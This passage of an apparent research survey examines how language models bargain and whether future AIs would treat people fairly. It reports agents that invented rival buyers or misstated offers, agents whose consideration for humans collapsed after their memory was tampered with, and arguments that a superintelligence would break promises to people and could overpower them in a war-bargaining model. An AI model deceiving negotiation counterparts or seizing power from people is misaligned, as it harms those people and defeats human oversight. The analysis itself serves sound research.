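| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |

Only the first five models offered more when the other player could refuse. GPT-5.1 gave and offered amounts close to people's. On average, people give 28% to 31% as dictators, depending on the estimate, and offer slightly more than 40% in ordinary ultimatum games. Opus 4.1 shared mostly when the other player could refuse, which suggests it was predicting that low offers would be refused. DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing as a dictator and very little as a proposer.

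Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models did not grasp the strategic side of the ultimatum game. This seems premature for Sonnet 4.5. An agent whose norm was to share a bit over a third, and who expected that to be enough to avoid rejection, would behave about the same in both games. But neither a norm nor a prediction about rejection explains why GPT-4 would give 49% to someone who could not refuse and 23% to someone who could. The ultimatum instructions argue for the lowest offer at greater length than the dictator instructions do, so one paragraph of argument may have been enough to halve GPT-4's offer.

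Other changes in wording mattered just as much. Both prompts opened by telling the model to respond as if it were human. Repeating this instruction near the end of the ultimatum prompt raised Kimi's offers by about 30 percentage points, Opus's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15, and lowered Sonnet's by 7. GPT-5.1 looks less human when its dictator gifts are grouped by the sum it had to divide. It gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000.

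DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Polachek and colleagues print two examples from the 20-rupee game. In both, the model recalled from earlier research that people often refuse offers below 20%, weighed this against the instructions' argument for offering 1 rupee, and chose to offer 5. It used the published experiments to predict how the responder would react. Araujo and Uhlig concluded from their models' explanations that copying answers from the literature plays little or no role. They may be right about copying, but a model can still use the literature to decide how little it can offer without being refused.

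### Evidence from inside a model and from the last round

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of generosity inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They gave it dictator-game prompts that differed in a single word, which made the decision-maker either generous or selfish. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find the features that differed most between the two cases. They then strengthened or weakened this pattern while the model answered a neutral prompt. The model's gifts moved towards an even split when they strengthened the pattern and towards zero when they weakened it.

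The same adjustment also raised or lowered the model's offers in the ultimatum game and the smallest offer it would accept. In a game where an investor must trust another player to return some of the money, it moved the average investment from 16% of the investor's funds up to 43% or down to 3%. It had almost no effect on three arithmetic puzzles, so it was not just making the model choose bigger numbers.

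This is evidence against at least the simplest form of pure imitation, in which the model memorises a separate answer for each game. If it had done that, we would not expect a pattern found in one game to work in the others. But all of these games are standard in the same literature, and none of them involves haggling over a real contract. The experiment also shows how someone with access to a model's internals could reduce its generosity.

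The last round of a repeated game offers another test of whether an agent is fair only because others can punish it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, including ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The models knew how many rounds there would be. A player who cooperates only to avoid retaliation should defect in round ten, because the other player can no longer retaliate.

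Gemini 3 Pro did this, cooperating more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in about 57% of final rounds, while people typically do so in 10% to 20%. The Claude models' cooperation looks like a norm that does not depend on punishment, but Affonso adds that they may simply not have worked backwards from the end of the game. The leading models also played only against fixed programs, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

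It is also unclear how well cooperation in these games predicts behavior in bargaining. Affonso found that models that cooperated more did not demand less when they bargained over a sum. Anthropic's models did offer 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game. However, the model that Polachek and colleagues call Opus 4.1 appears in their list of model identifiers as Opus 4.5, which Affonso also tested. If the list is right, the same model cooperated in most final rounds of one experiment but gave away 4% as a dictator in another, where the instructions explained that giving less would earn it more. Its fairness seems to depend heavily on how the game is described.

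### Whether the norm covers people as such

A fairness norm also has to specify who deserves fair treatment. People learn these norms by dealing with other people, but AI agents will deal with both people and machines and may not always know which.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, assigned 64 GPT-4o mini agents to two arbitrary groups. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff table. In one table, column 7 gave each recipient 12 points, and column 4 gave 15 to the member of the agent's own group and 9 to the outsider. When both recipients came from the same group, agents chose close to column 7 on average. When one came from each group, the average choice was 4.2. People also favour their own group in experiments of this kind, even when the groups are arbitrary.

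The favouritism disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, and the average choice went back to 6.7. The favouritism returned when they tampered with the agents' stored information to make them doubt that any real people were taking part. In the strongest version of this tampering, the average choice fell to 2.9, which means a split of roughly 16 to 8. Blocking unverified claims about identity from the agents' memory removed the bias again.

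Wang and colleagues explain this as a learned norm of treating humans well that applies only when the agent believes a human is there. Agents that doubted this treated people much as they had treated any other group of agents. This is a problem for the view because it makes consideration for people depend on recognising them. A purchasing agent that emails thousands of suppliers may not know which replies come from a person, and people who bargain through their own AI agents will look like machines. However, the evidence comes from a single small model that was dividing points between strangers, not bargaining.

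### Higher stakes, longer reasoning and orders to win

Higher stakes make some models less generous but do not generally make them greedy. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, the average offer from Llama 3.2 3B fell from about 83% of $10 to about 44% of $10,000, still above the average human offer. Of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers declined steadily as the stakes rose. The villagers in Andersen and colleagues' study reduced their offers from 24% to 12% as the sum rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees, while GPT-5.1 offered half of 20 rupees and 48% of 200,000.

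The stakes in these experiments were hypothetical. The villagers took their money home, but a language model gains nothing by keeping 190,000 imaginary rupees. The results show how models respond to a large number, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent that could use the money, or one whose training had rewarded it for winning.

Longer reasoning at first seemed a more serious problem for this view. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models from four developers with versions that reason at length before answering. The reasoning versions gave less in the dictator game. Giving fell from 50% to 42% for OpenAI's models, 47% to 30% for Google's, 49% to 28% for DeepSeek's and 41% to 32% for Anthropic's. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials and its reasoning model o1 in only 16. *Corrupted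 by Reasoning* (2025) found that in games where players contribute to a common fund, reasoning models free-rode on others' contributions much more often than conventional models, which almost never did.

Even so, the reasoning models in Li and Shirado's dictator game were about as generous as people. The effect of reasoning also varied by developer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas when it reasoned at length, compared with 100 when it did not. Reasoning also did not consistently make models more willing to accept low ultimatum offers. DeepSeek's reasoning model required a minimum offer of 22% on average, compared with 10% for its conventional model.

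Affonso's newer results give less reason to expect reasoning to make models less fair. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% to 40% of the time, with or without extended reasoning, and the larger Claude models cooperated around 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' work on Llama suggests the same. The features that most influenced its giving were more active during multi-step reasoning than during quick associations, and most of the fairness-related features were among them. A model that thinks for longer has more chance to notice that it could gain by being selfish, but it can also think about what would be fair. Training seems to affect which of these considerations prevails.

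The effect of instructions is a stronger objection to the view. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies as finding that models reject low offers unless told to act as purely rational maximisers. This matches the earlier finding that one sentence of instruction can make a model selfish. If a model drops a fairness norm when its user asks for the best price, the norm gives little protection to the person it is bargaining with.

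The user may not even need to ask. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had eight models bargain in seven games, including a version of the ultimatum game in which two copies of a model took turns proposing splits of $100. In some runs, the agents had only written instructions. In others, one agent could also consult a user, played by another model, who had to approve the deal.

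Agents with a user won 13.7% more for their side across all the games and 26% more in the ultimatum game. If the two copies had split the money evenly before, 26% more would mean about $63 instead of $50. The gain disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", so it came from what the user told the agent.

Mistreatment of the other side, by contrast, roughly doubled when a user was present, and it increased even when the user stayed neutral. Some agents threatened to go to other buyers who did not exist, or misstated what the other side had offered. This conduct was unrelated to how much money the agents won, so Pan and colleagues regard it as a failure and not a tactic. All the counterparts were AIs, so it is unknown whether the agents would have treated people the same way.

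Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which took part in that experiment, seem to be among the newest models with published ultimatum results. There appear to be no such results for GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4, and inferring their behaviour from earlier models would be risky. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over roughly the same period.

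## The view that advanced AIs will refuse unfair offers and threats

An agent that does not care about fairness may still refuse unfair offers, because people who know that it refuses them will offer it more. On this view, a capable agent decides in advance how it will answer every possible offer or threat, instead of judging each one when it arrives. Its best policy will include turning down some deals that would have left it better off than refusing them would. The view comes mostly from online forums about AI safety, and its supporters have argued for it with worked examples more than with experiments.

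### Choosing a policy instead of a move

The textbook responder in the ultimatum game accepts 1 out of 100 because the proposer has already made the offer, and refusing cannot improve it. This reasoning follows causal decision theory, in which an agent chooses the act with the best consequences from now on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game* (2016), argues that it fails when the proposer can predict the responder, perhaps by reading its code. Such a proposer will offer 1 to a responder who accepts anything, but 50 to one who refuses anything less, because a lower offer would earn the proposer nothing. Under Yudkowsky's alternative, logical decision theory, an agent picks the policy with the best results, counting its effect on anyone who predicts it, and follows that policy even after receiving a low offer.

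In a well-known example from philosophy, a driver finds a stranger dying in the desert and offers a lift into town for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver can tell whether the stranger really means to pay. The stranger gains nothing by paying once they reach town, but a stranger who would refuse to pay for that reason never gets the lift. Mikhail Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, says that an agent in this position can pay without having bound itself beforehand. It would not need to tear out a steering wheel, as Schelling's drivers do, to make its refusals credible.

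Advanced AI systems may not reason this way. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), points out that a causal reasoner that foresees the situation can get the same results by committing in advance. Competition would then not clearly favor policy reasoners. DiGiovanni adds that some forms of reinforcement learning produce causal reasoners in such problems.

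The same argument would also support a responder who refuses anything below 90, since a proposer who reasons move by move would then offer 90. Yudkowsky accepts this. But if the proposer chooses policies too, it can adopt one of never offering more than 10, and the argument so far doesn't determine who wins. Yudkowsky writes that nobody has derived a solution from first principles, and proposes an informal one in which each agent works out what division it considers fair and responds so that nobody gains by demanding more than that division gives them.

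Yudkowsky posted an early version in 2013, and *Cooperative Oracles* later put it into mathematical form. In that version, an agent may accept less than its fair share as long as the other side also gets less than it would under the fair deal. If a fair deal gives each side 100, the agent might settle for 98 when the other gets 99, or for 96 when the other gets 98. Two agents with different ideas of fairness can agree on a slightly wasteful deal, and neither gains by pretending to have a more self-serving idea of fairness. Some waste seems unavoidable, because Stuart Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid waste and remove the incentive to lie about what one wants. The 2016 version replaces the wasteful deals with a chance of refusal.

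Yudkowsky thinks people already behave somewhat like policy reasoners. In experiments by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, responders were far more likely to accept $2 out of $10 when they knew the rules stopped the proposer from offering more. A dislike of getting less than the other person cannot explain this, because the split is just as unequal either way. A policy reasoner would accept in that case, because a habit of refusing could not have produced a better offer. But someone who gets angry only at people who had a choice would also accept, and that seems the more natural explanation.

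### The probabilistic rule

A responder who refuses everything below 50 will fall out with anyone who sees fairness even slightly differently. If the proposer sincerely thinks that 49.9 is fair, both get nothing. Yudkowsky's rule refuses unfair offers only as often as it takes to make them unprofitable. If the fair share is 50 and the offer is q, the proposer keeps 100 − q, and the responder accepts with a probability just under

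50/(100 − q)

An offer of 20 leaves the proposer with 80, so the responder accepts slightly less than 50/80, or 62.5%, of the time. The proposer then averages slightly less than 50 (80 × 0.625) and would have done at least as well by offering an even split.

Yudkowsky raises the fraction to the power of 1.01 to get a slightly lower number. The table compares the results of that formula with human acceptance rates from an experiment he cites.

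| Offer | Chance of acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Chance that people accept | Proposer's average with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 96% | 48.0 |
| 40 | 83% | 49.9 | 33.3 | 79% | 47.4 |
| 30 | 71% | 49.8 | 21.4 | 45% | 31.5 |
| 20 | 62% | 49.8 | 12.4 | 27% | 21.6 |
| 10 | 55% | 49.7 | 5.5 | 20% | 18.0 |

The rule penalizes low offers much less than people do. A proposer who offers 10 instead of 50 loses 0.3 on average under the rule and 30 against human responders. Yudkowsky intends the penalty to be small because a low offer may come from an honest difference of opinion.

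Both sides still lose when they honestly disagree about what is fair. A proposer who sincerely thinks 60 out of 100 is their fair share will offer 40, and the responder will refuse about one time in six. On average the proposer gets 50 and the responder 33, so together they lose 17. The responder could have had 40 by always accepting, and recovers the missing 7 only if refusing brings better offers later.

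These losses would shrink if agents adjusted their ideas of fairness after a refusal. A commenter on Samin's post argued that real deals are far more complex than dividing a sum of money, and that without any adjustment the rule could be almost as bad as never giving in. This seems right for deals like an employment contract, where two reasonable people could disagree about pay, hours and notice. Samin answered that children learning to play together should adjust, but that an agent dealing with truly alien minds probably should not, and certainly not towards an unequal split.

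The rule is also easy to undermine, because it makes unfair offers only slightly unprofitable. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 30 with 70% probability, so the proposer averages 49. A few softer responders, whom Yudkowsky calls doves, accept it 90% of the time, which gives the proposer an average of 63. If more than 1 responder in 14 is a dove and the proposer cannot tell them apart, offering 30 earns more than offering 50. With the formula in the table, which leaves a smaller margin, about 1 dove in 78 is enough. A responder surrounded by doves therefore has to refuse more often than the formula requires, and Yudkowsky suggests that this may be why people are so harsh.

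Repeated offers cause another problem. Suppose the responder applies the rule to the first offer and, if it refuses, considers only fair offers after that. As another commenter noticed, a greedy proposer can then open low and fall back on an even split. If the opening offer is 10, the responder accepts it about 5/9 of the time, and the proposer averages 72 overall. Samin's answer is to refuse every early offer, explain the rule, haggle until the other side will go no further, and apply the rule only to the final offer. But the responder then has to recognise which offer is final. A buyer may come back with more money because another purchase fell through, and that buyer looks just like one who was bluffing.

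### Giving in to threats most of the time

Samin extends the rule to threats, using the game of chicken from the first section, where the winner gets 5, the driver who gives way loses 1 and a crash costs each driver 100. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2, and Samin treats this as the fair outcome. Now suppose that the other driver commits to going straight. If you swerve with probability p, the other driver averages

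5p − 100(1 − p)

This is less than 2 whenever p is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. Samin would therefore swerve 97% of the time. The threatener then averages 4.85 − 3 = 1.85 and would have done better by agreeing to the coin toss.

You average −3.97, however, whereas you would get −1 by always swerving. The policy is worth having only if it prevents enough threats. Suppose that everyone threatens a driver who always swerves, while only some people threaten a driver who follows the 97% rule and the rest agree to toss a coin. The rule does better than always swerving as long as fewer than about half of the others threaten anyway. The limit is about 3% for a driver who never swerves. Occasional refusal can therefore beat always swerving even when threats are much too common for constant refusal to do so, though supporters and critics often describe this view as flat refusal to give in to threats.

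Refusing some of the time works less well against a threatener with little to lose. If the other driver lost only 5 in a crash, you would have to refuse just over 30% of the time to make the threat unprofitable, and your average would drop to about −31. An AI system that its owner could restore from a backup might be such a threatener.

The policy does not apply to every unwelcome demand. A lender that says it will repossess your house unless you pay the mortgage would repossess it anyway to recover its money, and Samin agrees that ignoring the lender would be foolish. Samin uses "threat" to mean a plan to do something one would not otherwise want to do, in order to change someone else's behaviour. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, make a similar distinction. In their model, as in Schelling's account, a threat fails without a commitment if carrying it out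 would leave the threatener worse off. If carrying it out would benefit the threatener, success depends on whether the threatener could repeat the threat after being paid.

A threatener might bind itself by becoming too simple to negotiate with, like a stone with a threat written on it, or by sending a representative who has no authority to compromise. A commenter compared such representatives to customer-service staff whose job is to send people away without a refund. Samin would treat the stone or the representative the same way as whoever sent it, because otherwise everyone would have a reason to send one. This reasoning doesn't apply to a boulder that rolls down a hill by accident, since nobody sent it, so it makes sense to just get out of the way.

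An agent following this policy has to tell the two kinds of boulder apart. It also needs to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose, since the 97% is calculated entirely from the payoffs of 5, 2 and −100. If the agent knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, Samin advises not giving in at all, which brings back the full risk of a crash.

### Threateners who do not respond to the policy

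The 97% rule deters a threatener who knows about it and picks the best reply. DiGiovanni's main objection is that you cannot count on the threatener to do this. You refuse to adapt to the threatener's commitment because adapting would make you exploitable, and the threatener may refuse to adapt to your policy for the same reason, expecting that enough others will give in to an unconditional demand. A commenter on Samin's post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, made the same point.

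A demand can also be reasonable when an agent makes it but turn out disastrously. Suppose an AI agent called Bob is deciding whether to demand 70 out of 100 or ask for 50, which the other agent, Alice, would accept. If Alice refuses, both get nothing. Bob does better on average by demanding 70 if the chance that Alice gives in is above 50/70, or about 71%. Under the probabilistic rule, the chance is just below that, so Bob would ask for 50 if it knew Alice's policy. But Bob may put the chance at 80%, because most agents it has met gave in, and commit to the demand. On average, Bob loses almost nothing from this mistake, while Alice loses more than half of the 50 she would have received, so Bob has little incentive to correct it.

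Bob may be right about agents in general. In the game of chicken, if about 5% of drivers always swerve and the rest follow the 97% rule, a threatener who cannot tell them apart does better by threatening everyone. The rule-followers could restore deterrence by refusing more often. If they swerved only 90% of the time, threatening everyone would be worthwhile only if more than about 71% of drivers always swerved. But a rule-follower who was threatened anyway would then lose an average of 10.9 instead of 3.97.

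Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how refusing unfair offers could end in war. Agents that expect others to yield to commitments want to commit early, before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Because their standards differ, they fight when they meet years later.

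The two rules can give similar results. In the first section's example of a person who badly needs the first few units of money, the Nash solution gives that person 20 out of 100, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 23. If each agent insisted on its own rule, they would fight over a difference of about 3 units. If the needier side used the probabilistic rule instead, it would accept the offer of 20 units more than 90% of the time.

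### How commitments can become incompatible

DiGiovanni set out the problem more generally in June 2026, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Each bargains through a program, a procedure that can take the other's program into account. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

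Before they bargain, each agent can commit to limits on its own program, such as never accepting less than 50%. It can also open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or take time to think and develop better ways of committing. This phase ends when each knows which program the other has chosen. They then exchange demands and state what each will do if the talks fail. If Alice has committed to demanding 50% and Bob 70%, they cannot agree, and each does what it said it would do.

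*Taboo "equilibrium"* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains why Bob might not look at Alice's program before choosing its own, even though looking could help avoid a fight. If Bob looks first, it probably plans to adapt to whatever it finds, so Alice has an incentive to write a program that demands more from anyone who has looked. Bob can foresee this and may prefer to commit without looking, even at the risk of a fight. Bob would face the same problem if it wrote a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, because Alice could just as easily demand more from programs like that.

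The model greatly simplifies bargaining by assuming that every commitment is fully credible, that neither agent has private information, and that only two agents take part, so reputation plays no role. Reputation could matter a great deal, because a record of refusing threats is the usual way to deter them. The model also leaves out the choices that human developers make. DiGiovanni argues only that intelligence and the ability to commit do not rule out a clash, not that one is inevitable.

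### How defenders of the view reply

Samin and Yudkowsky would say that the timing of a commitment should not matter, because an agent can respond to a demand for 70 in the same way whether Bob made it this morning or a century ago. This is a good answer to the worry that whoever commits first will win everything, but it does not prevent a fight when Bob has already committed and Alice refuses. The probabilistic rule still limits the damage, because Alice refuses a fixed demand for 70 only about 29% of the time.

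DiGiovanni grants that fair demands also have the advantage that more agents will accept a symmetric demand than a greedy one. DiGiovanni does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. The dispute is partly about how confident one should be.

Some defenders expect highly capable agents to reason so similarly that each can assume the other will choose as it does. DiGiovanni doubts this, because two agents can share a decision theory and still differ in their evidence, their picture of the situation or the shortcuts they use when they lack time to think. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, and the best way to bargain depends on the opponent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* makes a similar case even for arbitrarily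 capable agents, and adds that letting agents read each other's code could make aggressive commitments more credible and so more tempting.

Greater intelligence may not help agents coordinate as much as one would hope. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* compares the task to beating a copy of yourself at Go, which does not get easier as you improve. Smarter agents get better at coordinating, but also at getting a larger share for themselves. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligence could avoid outside influence by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Its author found a potentially fatal flaw within days and now presents the proposal as a way to stop a small clash from escalating.

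The 2013 idea of settling on a slightly wasteful deal would also make clashes less destructive. But DiGiovanni describes an AI that expects its opponent to back down and does not much mind a fight. This AI might refuse to take part, reasoning that its opponent would demand more if a clash were less dangerous. The opponent could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved in a situation that never arose. Researchers have proposed other ways to make conflict less harmful, including surrogate goals, which a later section describes.

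On balance, the objection refutes the claim that nobody would ever threaten a capable agent. It is a weaker argument against refusing some of the time, which in the chicken example benefits the agent even if nearly half of the others threaten regardless.

### AI agents that refuse on behalf of a population

Agents that refuse unfair offers could also change how people bargain with each other. Song and colleagues compared two kinds of AI agent in the population model described earlier, where people offer either 10% or 50%. AI responders refused anything below 50%, and AI proposers offered 50% to everyone.

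AI responders that refused low offers promoted fairness much more than generous AI proposers did. When people copied each other almost at random, a single AI responder was enough to make both human proposers and human responders fair, while a single generous proposer had its full effect only on proposers. When people almost always copied the higher earner, generous proposers had no effect without AI responders. A person who accepts any offer gets the same 50% from a generous AI as a person who refuses low offers, and also earns money from the low offers the other person refuses. Generosity to everyone therefore gives people no reason to refuse low offers. Refusals, however, reduce what greedy proposers earn.

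The earlier figure of 58 AI responders under this stronger form of copying deserves some caution. By the model's payoff formulas, a proposer who offers 10% to a group of 58 refusers and 100 humans who accept anything still averages 57% of the sum. Low offers remain more profitable than fair ones until there are 80 refusers. The advantage of refusing over giving is more trustworthy than the exact number, because it also appeared in averages over many payoffs and strengths of copying.

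These AI responders refuse every low offer, whereas Yudkowsky recommends refusing them with some probability. Under his rule, a proposer who offers 10% averages just under 50% from each AI responder and gets 90% from each person who accepts anything. The proposer's overall average stays above 50% unless people who accept anything make up less than about 1% of all responders. The rule may protect the agent that follows it, but it would do almost nothing to protect those people. An AI agent meant to protect people in general would have to refuse more often than it needs to for its own sake.

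### Bargaining with a policy that nobody can see

A policy of refusing deters only those who know about it. AI agents might be able to read each other's code, but a person who offers an AI agent 40 and gets a refusal cannot tell whether it is following a rule, bluffing or making a mistake. Its developer could announce the policy, but so could a developer whose agent was bluffing. A public record of past refusals, which one of Samin's commenters suggested, would be better evidence, but it would take time to build up because an agent that follows the rule refuses only one in six offers of 40. Someone who watched ten of these offers would have a 16% chance of seeing no refusals.

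People may also object to the randomness. Another commenter asked how anyone could follow the rule in real life without being accused of gambling with lives. An AI system that chose to crash in 3% of confrontations would be hard to defend to its passengers, even if the policy had prevented many others.

The outcome also depends on what the agent thinks is fair. Suppose an AI agent and a person are dividing 100, and the agent considers 70 its fair share but the person offers it 50. Under the rule, the agent accepts just under 60% of the time, so the person gets an average of just under 30, slightly less than they would get by offering 70. A rule meant to punish greed would therefore penalize an even split. Yudkowsky argues that nobody gains by inflating their idea of a fair share, but this assumes that the other side follows the rule too, and a person who needs the deal may just give the agent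 70.

An even split is not always easy to identify either. Yudkowsky gives the example of a used car that is worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to its only buyer. Splitting the surplus evenly gives a price of $6,500. If the buyer thinks $6,000 is fair and offers that, an AI seller using the rule would refuse about a quarter of the time. To work out the even split, the seller has to know that the car is worth $8,000 to the buyer. If the buyer convinces it that the car is worth only $7,000 to them, the seller will consider $6,000 fair, so people bargaining with an agent like this would have good reason to hide how much they want things.

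The policy could also apply to punishment. Samin argues that the threat of jail would not work on smarter agents when its only purpose is deterrence. A commenter disagreed, saying that even a smart individual should take the threat seriously because a state has an interest in carrying out its punishments to deter everyone else. If Samin is right, the fines and penalties that deter companies and people could fail against the most capable AI systems unless enforcing them also served another purpose, such as compensating victims or preventing further harm.

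## The view that bargaining ends once AIs can overpower people

The stranger in the desert gets a lift because the driver can tell who means to pay. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think people would be in a much worse position than that driver if they made a deal with a young AI. In the deal they consider, an AI still weak enough to shut down promises to use a good part of the universe's resources on a future people would find wonderful, if people let it grow into a superintelligence. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares advise people to refuse, because they expect the AI to keep everything for itself once nobody can stop it.

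### Why the AI might break its promise

One reason for this view is that an AI would probably not value keeping promises for its own sake. People often keep a promise even after the other side has done its part and has nothing more to give. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as an evolutionary shortcut. The benefits of a good reputation come much later, so a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than honesty only when reputation was at stake. An AI could work out when honesty would help it without having any such dislike, and its training is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. Even if training did leave it with some drive related to promises, they expect the drive to be so strange that keeping human beings thriving would not be the best way to satisfy it.

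They add that people often break their word when they are much stronger than the other side. European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. But they note that some Europeans mostly kept their agreements, and that many rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously. This history suggests that power makes betrayal tempting but not certain.

The other reason is practical. People could not punish a superintelligence for breaking a promise, and it would gain nothing further by keeping one, as in the last round of a repeated game.

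An AI might try to bind itself to a deal while it is still weak. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a developer who learns that a reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the developer's own AI. The developer and its AI both badly want a deal. But even if the AI could bind its future self, the developer could not tell whether the AI had done so, was lying, or was wrong about what it would later want.

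They compare this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the seller wants $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. If sellers can spot buyers who know nothing about engines, they will show those buyers the broken cars, and the chance of getting a working one will be far below 80% even when most cars on the lot run well. The AI could offer people tools for reading its mind, but they would have no way to check the tools. An AI clever enough to design good safeguards could also build in a way around them.

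Two superintelligences might be better able to trust each other. In 2014 the institute published work on FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even when their code is completely different. Each has a reason to be trustworthy because the other can read its code. To trust a young AI, people would need to know both its present intentions and what it would decide once it was far more capable, when it may well not feel bound by its earlier promises.

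The argument about checking is stronger than the one about honour. Affonso's results for the Claude models suggest that training can produce cooperation that does not depend on punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals but expect that a superintelligence would not, and no experiment on today's models can confirm or rule that out. But even if half of all young AIs would keep their word, someone who could not tell which ones would face a 50% chance of losing everything.

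### What each side could get by fighting

An AI that can win a conflict may still prefer to avoid one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight, given that both could avoid the losses of war by agreeing on a division beforehand. His bargaining model also applies to an AI and people dividing resources whose total value is set to 1.

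Suppose that the AI would win with probability p and that the winner takes everything. Fighting costs the AI cA and people cH. On average, the AI gets p − cA from fighting, and people get 1 − p − cH. If the AI instead takes a share x by agreement, people keep 1 − x. Both sides prefer this to fighting when

x > p − cA and 1 − x > 1 − p − cH

which means that x lies between p − cA and p + cH. The width of this range is cA + cH, so the costs of fighting create the room for a deal. The table uses cA = 0.05 and cH = 0.1. The last column applies Nash's rule from the first section, with fighting as the disagreement point.

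| AI's chance of winning | AI's average from fighting | People's average from fighting | People's share in deals that beat fighting | People's share under Nash's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | −0.09 | 0 to 0.06 | 0 |

A deal is still possible when the AI is almost certain to win. But the most people can get is 1 − p + cA, where p is the AI's chance of winning and cA is its own losses from fighting. As p approaches 1, this shrinks towards cA. Nash's rule gives people nothing at p = 0.99, because avoiding a ruinous war counts as a gain for them. If a stronger AI could also win with losses of only 0.001, people could get at most about a thousandth of the total once its victory was certain.

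People could still agree to terms with an AI that can overpower them, so bargaining doesn't necessarily end at that point. But the terms might be hardly better for people than losing to it.

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies Fearon's model to AIs with roughly human levels of power. It leaves out much stronger AIs because, Goldstein argues, the model is of little use when one side would lose almost nothing by fighting, as when a person treads on an anthill.

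Even when rivals are more evenly matched, the deal can fail if they disagree about who would win. Fearon gives the example of two players dividing $100 who can each pay $20 to fight for all of it. If both put their chances at 50%, fighting is worth $30 to each, and many divisions would give both players more than that. If both are certain they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AIs because AI capabilities are hard to measure, there has never been a war of this kind to learn from, and many people may assume that AIs will always be obedient tools.

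### When the AI is getting stronger

A deal can also fail when both sides agree exactly on the odds. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1. If the two sides fight in the first period, the AI wins with probability 0.3, and the winner takes everything in both periods. If they wait, the AI would win a fight in the second period with probability 0.95. Fighting still reduces the AI's payoff by 0.05 and people's by 0.1.

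| | People's total | AI's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fight now | 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.30 | 2 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.55 |
| Peace without a binding promise | at most 1.10 | at least 0.90 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 0.4 for people later | 1.40 | 0.60 |

Without a binding promise, the most the AI can give people is everything in the first period. In the second period, it can get 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 by fighting, so it will not accept less. People therefore get at most 0.10 in that period and 1.10 overall, which is less than they would get by fighting now. Refusing unfair offers, as the previous section recommends, would not change this, because the 0.10 already assumes that people hold out for the best terms the AI would accept.

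Both sides would prefer the deal in the last row to fighting. But by the second period, people have already given the AI the time it needed. The AI could then get 0.90 by breaking its promise, compared with 0.60 by keeping it. People can foresee this, so they do not believe the promise, even though the AI would gladly have bound itself to it at the start. Fearon stresses that a declining side in this position fights because of the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack.

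In this example, people have a reason to fight whenever the AI's later chance of winning is greater than

2 × (its chance now) + cA + cH

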